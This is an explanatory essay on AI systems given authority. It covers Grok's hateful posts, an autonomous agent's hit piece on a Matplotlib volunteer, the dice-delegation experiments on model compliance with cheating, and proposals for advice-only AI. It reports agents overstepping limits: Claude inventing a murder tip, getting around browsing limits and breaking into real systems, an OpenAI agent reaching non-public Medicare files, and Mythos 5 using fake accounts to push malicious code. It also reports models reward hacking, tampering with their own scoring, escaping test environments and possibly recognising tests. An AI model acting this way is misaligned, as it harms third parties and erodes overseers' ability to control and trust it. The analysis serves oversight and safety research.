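Any editor would have stopped the reply praising Hitler, and the reply about South African farmers under a photo of a dog was just as easy to spot. The accusation against Steinberg would have been harder to catch, because nothing in the draft showed that Grok had misidentified the person in the screenshot. An editor in a hurry might have cut the remark about her surname and left the rest. The February fault would probably have got through, since an answer that leaves out certain sources looks like any other answer. Users discovered it by asking Grok to show its "thought process", which included the instruction to leave those sources out.

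Reading every reply would take many editors. The members of Congress wrote that Grok repeated a single antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, and its total output must have been much larger. If it wrote 100,000 replies a day (an invented figure) and an editor needed 30 seconds for each, reading them would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour days. A large company could afford this, but on an ordinary day almost every reply would be harmless, and people who look for rare errors miss many of them, as the students searching for cancerous cells did. Users would also wait longer for answers.

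Reading a sample of Grok's replies would probably have caught the July failure. By the rule of three, if 1% of replies are hateful, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Five editors could read that many in half an hour. xAI could have done this before the update went live by running the new instructions on old posts and having people read the results. A sample would probably miss a single reply that falsely accuses someone. To protect that person, xAI could hold any reply that accuses a named private person until an editor approves it, and let Grok answer most other questions immediately.

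An automatic filter is cheaper than editors but can miss things. On 8 July xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025) notes that neither X nor xAI had explained whether they had tried to do this before.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Grok posts when a user tags it, but an AI agent with its own website can pick its own subjects. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In the agent's test, the new code cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, closed the submission because the task was for human contributors.

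In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to reduce its volunteers' workload. The project had also reserved this task to help beginners learn, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and not worth the effort, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

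The agent published a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website, accusing him of gatekeeping and hypocrisy, and linked to the post from the closed request. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned.

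The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran it on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines. He had told it to schedule its own work, which included finding projects, submitting code and checking for mentions. He described the project as a "social experiment" and said he gave the agent very little guidance, mostly short messages such as "Respond how you want". He said he did not start the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported negative feedback, he said, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the post appeared.

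The agent also had standing instructions in a file called SOUL.md, where it was described as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and not let anyone "bully or intimidate" it. It was not to "be an asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file contained no mention of Shambaugh and no instruction to attack critics. The agent could edit the file too, and the operator said he didn't know which model had added or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down".

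If the operator is telling the truth, he supplied the combative tone and the means to publish, and the agent chose the target and the method. He has an obvious reason to play down his part. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and had published the post eight hours in, which he considers good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern suggests that nobody was typing each step, but it would look the same if the operator had sent one message telling the agent to retaliate. Shambaugh has since said that he believes the operator. If the operator had required the agent to get his approval before publishing, he would either have stopped the post or clearly shared responsibility for it.

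### Who did the bullying

The Wall Street Journal reported that an AI had "bullied" Shambaugh. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, objected that such stories present software as autonomous and leave out the people who configured it. The group said that, in its experience, AI in experiments stops looking autonomous once the instructions and set-up are public. It asked whether a person had told the agent to react angrily, and argued that researchers should study who is liable for harmful software instead of looking for autonomous machines. The group wrote this before the operator came forward, and it wrongly suspected a laboratory experiment, possibly connected to Anthropic.

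The objection is right about responsibility, because the operator gave an agent with belligerent instructions a website and let it publish there unsupervised. A comment from the agent's account disputed his responsibility, arguing that a boss can dismiss a subordinate but an operator can do little more than add a note to the prompt. But the operator could also switch the agent off, and Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that he eventually deleted the virtual machine it ran on.

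But in this case the agent had some autonomy, because the instructions that became public don't fully account for what it did. SOUL.md makes the agent's rudeness unsurprising, but few people reading it beforehand would have predicted that the agent would search a volunteer's record for material to use against him. Calling the agent a bully obscures the operator's part, but it wasn't a mere tool either, since the operator may not have known what it was about to publish.

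Whether the operator ordered the attack matters for prevention, although Shambaugh thinks it matters little because harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. Liability can deter people who order attacks, but an operator who never meant to attack anyone needs a reason to check what his agent publishes. Shambaugh's proposals, which include making operators liable and agents traceable to them, would help in both cases.

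### After publication

Corrections reach only some of the people who saw the original. xAI deleted many of Grok's posts, but users had already taken screenshots. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post and not to his reply. His count was informal and he was the person under attack, but it is plausible that people believed the only version they had read. Shambaugh was also better prepared than most people would be, because he knew the post's author was an AI agent, understood how such agents worked and had time to draft a response the same day.

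Publications with editors make mistakes of this kind too. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology news site Ars Technica had to withdraw an article about the dispute because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect.

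Responsibility was much less clear for Grok and the Matplotlib agent. xAI blamed its employees and its old code at different times, while Musk also said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which shifts some of the blame to users. The Matplotlib agent's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. In the humanities grants case, McMahon refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for answers that its officials had adopted. By the same principle, xAI would be answerable for Grok's posts and the operator for his agent's, but Shambaugh would first have to identify him.

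## Agents given a goal instead of instructions

The man who ran the Matplotlib agent told it what he wanted done and let it choose how to do it. Most people use AI agents this way, because an agent that needs every step written out saves little work. But a stated goal rarely covers everything the person cares about, and the agent has to guess the rest or ignore it. It can then pursue an unintended objective even if its program has no faults.

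Detailed instructions don't guarantee good results either, as Michigan's fraud program showed. But anyone who read its rules beforehand could have seen that they treated silence as proof of fraud. An agent given a goal hasn't chosen its methods yet, so nobody can check them beforehand.

### When the score and the aim come apart

Suppose a phone company has an agent handle complaints for 10 hours a day and scores it by how many it closes. Solving a complaint takes 30 minutes. Sending a polite reply that settles nothing, then closing the file, takes 3 minutes. If the agent spends h hours solving complaints and the rest sending empty replies, its score is

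2h + 20·(10 − h) = 200 − 18h

The company hopes that h, the number of hours the agent spends on real work, will be 10, so that the agent closes 20 complaints and solves all of them. But the score is highest when h is 0 and the agent closes 200 complaints without solving any. Each hour of real work lowers the agent's score by 18 points.

The company could take away 2 points whenever a customer complains again. If half the customers who get an empty reply complain again, an empty reply is worth nothing on average, and the agent scores higher by solving problems. But the agent could also move the complaint form to a page that few people find. If only one in ten then complains again, an empty reply is worth 0.8 points on average, and an hour of empty replies earns 16 points, compared with 2 for an hour of real work.

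Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to raise it. Human clerks game their targets too, though they usually know what the company meant and may be ashamed if caught. Greater ability can make the problem worse, since an agent too limited to think of the empty reply would have solved 20 complaints a day.

Something similar happened in February 2026 while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one reward was meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept earning it by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded three days of training, partly for this reason, and changed the tasks.

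### Reporting dice for money

The phone company did not want empty replies, but people are sometimes happy with a dishonest method that they would rather not ask for. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the example of a ride-hailing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares. The algorithm probably did this because it had a vague profit goal, without anyone telling it to.

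Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people use such vagueness. Most of their 13 experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and claiming ten sixes earned 60.

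In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. People in one group themselves reported the rolls. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a program, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting oneself | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Said which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
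| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A general goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the last three groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

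Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. To cheat by explicit rules, a participant has to write down that the program should report a 1 as a 6, for example. With the dial, she only has to indicate that she cares about profit, and the program works out which rolls to change. The drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, suggests that having a program do the reporting makes cheating somewhat easier even when the person must spell it out.

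The true share of people who meant to cheat could be lower than 85%, because only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial counted as honest, and some people who chose a middle setting may have thought it a reasonable compromise. Confusion cannot explain the whole result, though. If everyone had picked one of the seven settings at random, about 14% would have landed on the honest end, close to the 15% observed, but only 14% would have chosen the "maximize profit" end. At least 28% did, since the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that over 84% were dishonest and that between a third and a half of those cheated as much as possible. The result also held when the researchers relabelled the dial.

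### Who obeys a dishonest order

People give language models their goals in ordinary sentences, so they can send the same kind of request to a human. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. The dial or the choice of examples seems to have done more to make people willing to ask for cheating in the earlier studies than the fact that a machine would carry out the request.

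The agents' behavior differed much more than the requests did. The researchers passed the instructions to 975 people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people complied, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In another test with the same kind of request, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. The gap between people and GPT-4 remained when each got instructions written for the other, so differences in wording did not cause it.

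Dishonesty can therefore increase even if nobody asks for more of it. Out of 100 orders to cheat fully, the human agents would carry out 42 and GPT-4 93. An employer who replaces staff with software loses the subordinates who would have refused. Michigan's contractor similarly wanted to get around caseworkers who were reluctant to find fraud.

A fourth study used a tax game in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. People did ask for slightly more cheating from machines in this study, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. When instructed to cheat fully, 26% of human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in 61% of its responses.

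Given those instructions, people and GPT-4 were equally likely to declare the full income, at 35% each. But 39% of the people declared only part of it, against 4% for GPT-4. So in this game GPT-4 refused to cheat as often as people did, and the difference between them came from people who cheated but still declared some of the income.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. When given a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the three newer models still mostly went along with cheating in the die-roll task. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. This is discouraging because whoever writes such a ban has to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

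### What the dice cannot settle

The participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice, and their cheating had no visible victim. People may be more careful when a lie could lose them their job or hurt a customer, or less careful when there is more to gain. The participants were also all American. Companies have since replaced the language models many times, so the 79% to 98% compliance rates are weak evidence about today's models. The finding about the dial is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns how people behave and the program behind the dial was very simple.

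The die appeared on a screen, so the researchers could know the true roll. People tend to be more honest in this version of the task, and it may have deterred those who had to type in a false number themselves more than those who only had to turn a dial. If so, the gap between 95% and 15% is larger than it would be if the rolls were private.

The second study closely repeats the first, and the tax game shows that machines' greater compliance isn't limited to the dice task. Both come from the same team, so they provide weaker support than an independent replication would.

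After trying the task each way, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest always leaving people that option. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If customers choose AI agents this way, an agent that acts dishonestly on their behalf could sell better than an honest one.

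### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server, reached data reserved for authorised or paying users, or got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

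Most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The phone company's agent would do the same if it treated getting past every obstacle to a higher score as part of its job.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False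 Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The task on that page was to provide information about a murder. Claude had none, so it made some up, and nothing seems to have prevented it from doing so. The list of bans failed because whoever wrote it had not thought of this way to do harm, which is also why the general warnings failed in the dice experiments.

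A person approving each submission would probably have stopped the tip, because even someone who knew nothing about the case would know that a language model could not have been an eyewitness on the street. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached them, they might have wasted time on it or looked for a suspect who did not exist.

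Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it. The police told the Associated Press they learned of it only when the company notified them nine days later, on the Wednesday before the report came out. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, which is harder to excuse as caution than the delay in reporting, because it means nobody was watching closely enough to notice a model writing to the police.

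The company has since notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably detect these actions.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In a comparable case in Australia in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public health care reached parts of the Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal is meant for anyone to download figures about it, so the agent had good reason to be on the site. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's finding that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

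OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about how serious this was. OpenAI found that the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal records. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) covers both accounts and the delay.

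Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* reports that Albanese raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned why the company had taken so long. The government may have been slow too, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra. By Fortune's count, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour that September.

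In both countries a public body waited about twelve weeks to hear what an agent had done on its website.

### Careless goal, faulty setting or learned disposition

When an agent misbehaves while pursuing a goal, someone may have stated the goal carelessly, for example by leaving out an obvious limit. The environment may have been set up wrongly, as when a tester leaves open a connection that should be closed. Or the model may have learned in training to put finishing tasks above almost everything else, so that it would misbehave under many different goals. All three explanations can be partly true of one incident, but they need different fixes. Rerunning the task with one thing changed can help identify which explanations apply.

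| Explanation | What to change in the rerun | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless goal | State the missing limit and keep the model and setting the same | The behaviour stops |
| Fault in the setting | Correct the fault and keep the model and goal the same | The behaviour stops, and does not move to some other target |
| Disposition learned in training | Give the same goal and setting to models with different training | Some models misbehave and others do not |

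In four of Anthropic's other 2026 incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been given a simulated exercise and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not think this mistake fully explained the break-ins. Its preliminary finding was that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

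Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, so a mistaken connection cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

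A careless goal could still have contributed to those nine runs. If AISI repeated the exercise with clearer limits and the true rate stayed at 9 in 43, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row would be

(34/43)²⁰ ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. Twenty clean runs would therefore be good evidence that the wording mattered. Rare events like the Philadelphia tip are much harder to test in this way, because thousands of reruns might produce no second example even if nothing had changed.

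Comparing models gives some support to the third explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may notice when they are being tested. A rerun cannot tell which is true if the model recognises it as a test. Records of ordinary work, tests that look just like it, or methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model would help.

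The most direct evidence about training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on, taken from its real training material. In simulated exercises, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce a general willingness to do harm for the sake of a task. It doesn't show how much of that willingness the released models picked up, because the experiment concentrated flaws that are normally a small part of training. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the sole cause of the incidents.

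Some flawed tasks got into the real training because human reviewers dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. In the spring, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month to check them and flagged over 10% for problems including cheating, broken tasks and configuration mistakes.

A carelessly worded goal looks like the best explanation for the Philadelphia tip, but it may not be a complete one. Nobody had told Claude not to submit forms, yet a sensible temp with the same instructions would not have invented a witness to a murder. Researchers could test this by giving other models the same loose instructions and a copy of the page on a private server. If most of them left the form alone, better wording would fix only part of the problem. For the Medicare portal, the server's records would be more useful than this test. They could show whether anyone who guessed an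 address could open the files or whether the agent had to get past a barrier, as the Australian government says it did.

Users and testers can fix an agent's goals and environment themselves. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. It has added a program to its own security tests that blocks an attempt to break out before the action runs, then alerts a person. These measures don't change what a model has learned to do in situations nobody foresaw, which only its developer can change. Some researchers would rather build AI that has no goals to pursue.

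## The proposal to build AI that only advises

For more than a decade, some researchers have argued that developers should build the most capable AI so that it can only answer questions. It would explain, predict and recommend, and people would do everything else. Such a system could not have sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, although it might have drafted one for someone else to send. Most supporters also want the AI to have no goals, so that it has no reason to slant its advice.

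Withholding authority from an AI system is easy in theory. The debate has mostly been about whether a very capable system can function without goals, and whether its owners would limit it to advising for long.

### Tool AI and oracle AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute expected very capable AI to pursue goals and hoped to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky thought that if it switched on such an AI, disaster was more than 90% likely, even if 100 experts had checked the argument for the AI's safety. He proposed "tool AI" as a simpler option that he believed the institute had overlooked.

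Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both start by using the data they have to calculate which action would best achieve some goal, such as a short journey. A tool then displays the result, along with the alternatives and the likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the second. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since nothing rewards it for getting its advice accepted.

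Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year that displaying the result is harder than it sounds. A map fits on a screen, but a chess program's reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its user cannot check the prediction herself. The programmer has to give the tool a rule for selecting what to show her. A rule that favours explanations leading to good results may favour false ones, while one that favours only accurate beliefs may count a true but devastating message as a success.

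Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally advises. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval. These examples show that people happily let software act, though mostly on narrow tasks that engineers have tested thoroughly. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but argued that getting the mathematics right would not be much easier.

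In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined a system similar to the tool, the *oracle AI*, which only answers questions. They analysed several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. An oracle with goals can pursue them through its answers, because people can act on what they read. Karnofsky objected that writers on oracles usually imagined a confined AI with goals, whereas his tool would have no goals and need no confinement.

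Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced a broader change in his views on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, had convinced him that agents might be easier and quicker to build than tools. He had also counted on users being able to see how a system reached its answer, which modern neural networks made difficult. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

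### Why tools turn into agents

The best-known argument that tool AIs will not last comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent.

AI systems that act will be more useful than those that only advise because people want results. A traveller would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. A person who approves every step also limits how fast the work can go. If approval takes up a share *h* of the original total time, faster software can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose a program prepares a loan file in nine minutes and an officer approves it in one. If the program becomes ten times faster, the file takes 1.9 minutes, more than half of which is the officer's time. Even if the program were instantaneous, the process would be only ten times as fast as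 before. A lender therefore gains more by removing the officer as the software improves.

People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders, but later the players mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

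Gwern's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. A program that can choose which examples to study, how long to think or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. An agent can also always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can.

This argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as concentrating on one part of an image, happen inside the computer, so a system could take them and still leave a person free to reject its conclusion. Language models have also learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text, which requires no action in the world. Acting matters more when a system needs new data. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. That is sensible, but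 a tool can become an agent as people stop reviewing its steps.

A system administrator described the same progression in the comments under Karnofsky's post. He routinely writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He said it took long experience to learn to do this without causing damage, and that he still got surprises.

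The AI's advice may also favor giving it authority. *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks for the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources she has, including the AI itself. If the AI plans better and works faster than her staff, the best plan may be to put it in charge. That recommendation could be honest and even correct, in which case she would have to turn down good advice to keep the AI as an adviser.

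### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. People could use it for research, as a check on AI agents, and to help design more capable AI safely.

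Bengio and his co-authors trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which teaches a model to influence its readers. A chatbot can therefore flatter people even though nobody gave it that aim. If this is right, Karnofsky was wrong to assume that software that only displays answers has no reason to mislead.

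*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the design, which has three stages. The first sorts the training data. Most text is recorded only as a claim that somebody made, and the system separately estimates whether the claim is true. Direct measurements, proofs and the like are recorded as facts.

An invented example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose half of all new drugs are safe. Companies call a drug safe 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it is not. A model that imitates companies will call a new drug safe in 87.5% of cases. A model that treats the company's statement as evidence will calculate

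P(safe, given the claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

so the claim hardly moves it from 50%. If an independent trial then finds no problems, which happens for 90% of safe drugs and 20% of unsafe ones, the estimate rises to 84%.

In the second stage, developers train a "Predictor" to give such probabilities for any statement that is true or false. They train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its forecasts. They are also not allowed to choose between two versions of it by seeing which does better in use. Bengio and colleagues call the result "disinterested". The Predictor can forecast what a liar or a schemer would do, much as a criminologist can, without a stake in the outcome. A companion program, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of an argument, and the Predictor estimates how likely each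 one is to be true.

The third stage is ordinary code that people can inspect, which decides what to release. It can also use the Predictor as a *guardrail* for an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail first uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the patch is to cause particular harms. It then compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the patch, and blocks the patch if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the chance of an outage is 0.1% without the patch and 0.5% with it, the difference is about 1.6. A threshold of 1 would block that patch but allow one that raised the risk only to 0.2%, a difference of about 0.7.

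People have to list the harms and set the threshold, and they can get either wrong. A guardrail that blocks actions without asking anyone is also a deciding system, though it can only refuse. It has much less power than an agent, but blocking a harmless action still has drawbacks, as does a human reviewer overturning a correct decision.

The 2026 paper includes a theorem that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor by accident is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million, but the theorem does not supply these numbers. Bengio and his co-authors give plausible arguments, rather than measurements, that *R* is tiny because serious harm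 would take many coordinated wrong forecasts, and that *C* is modest because training never rewards consequences.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, malicious users, attempts to trick the Predictor or the safety of agents that people build around it. The last gap is a problem because it is easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could ask it what to do next to reach a goal, do it, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical guardrails, security and the law to prevent this.

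By late 2026 the published work was mainly a detailed design, accompanied by a proof. The July paper lists requirements for sorting the data but gives no finished algorithm, and in September *AI Safety* still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements that would need independent verification and operational controls. Nobody yet knows whether a Predictor trained this way would be as capable as an ordinary model.

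### The case against full autonomy

Some critics of agents would settle for less than an AI that only advises. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would allow agents as long as people keep some control. They describe five levels:

| Level | What the AI model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Everything the program does |
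| Router | Which path the program takes | How each step works |
| Tool call | How the program uses its functions | What the functions are |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed descriptions of AI agents in research, news and marketing, and sorted the promised benefits and the risks by the values they affect, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that risks to people grow as users give up control. At a low level of autonomy, an inaccurate model might pick the wrong function, while at a higher level one error can lead to a chain of others. An agent that can write and run any code could also override the controls on it. They conclude that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk than fully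 autonomous ones.

The analysis does not measure how often agents cause harm, so it cannot show at what level of autonomy the risks begin to outweigh the benefits. The paper also acknowledges that some benefits grow with autonomy. For instance, an agent that guides a blind person around busy staircases is more useful if it needs less direction.

The scale also measures autonomy rather than authority, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Michigan's fraud program followed fixed rules and wrote no code, so it would belong at or near the bottom of the scale, yet it took people's tax refunds. A ban on full autonomy would not have protected the people Michigan wrongly accused. An agent that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer, then gives a scientist its results, would be near the top but could still be an adviser.

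The economist Daron Acemoglu prefers advisers for reasons that would apply even if agents made no mistakes. In a column in Gulf Times, he argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that an industry focused on autonomous agents will automate more jobs. He also argues that uncompromising agents can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a part is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40 to make, so a sale creates $60 for them to share. If the seller has no other customer, a buyer whose agent will never pay more than $45 can keep $55 of the $60. But if the seller's agent will never accept less than $95, there is no sale and both lose. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Most people lack the nerve to be so uncompromising, and they can still compromise if their AI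 only advises them.

This is a real danger, but it depends on how people train their agents. A company that keeps losing sales to deadlocks may instruct its agent to settle for a reasonable share. Companies already restrict their human negotiators with fixed price lists and strict policies. But human negotiators sometimes bend the rules to save a deal, which an obedient agent may not do.

### Choosing from someone else's shortlist

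All of these proposals assume that advice is safe, or at least safer, because a person decides. One weakness of that assumption, as Park argued about business managers, is that the adviser controls the options. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) use "selection power" to mean control over which options the system generates, which of them it shows and how it describes them. Even if every option shown complies with the rules and every explanation looks reasonable, the omissions can steer the result.

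Suppose ten plans are possible and the adviser shows a manager three, from which she always picks the one she likes best. If the adviser knows her tastes, it can get her to choose any plan except her two least favourite by showing that plan with two she likes less. She may end up with her eighth choice out of ten and believe it was the best available, even though she was free to refuse all three and nobody lied to her.

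An advisory system that has learned to leave out unusual plans, or that fails to mention a drawback people care about, will steer its users even without deliberate manipulation. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to display the alternatives, but when there are millions, any tool must leave most of them out.

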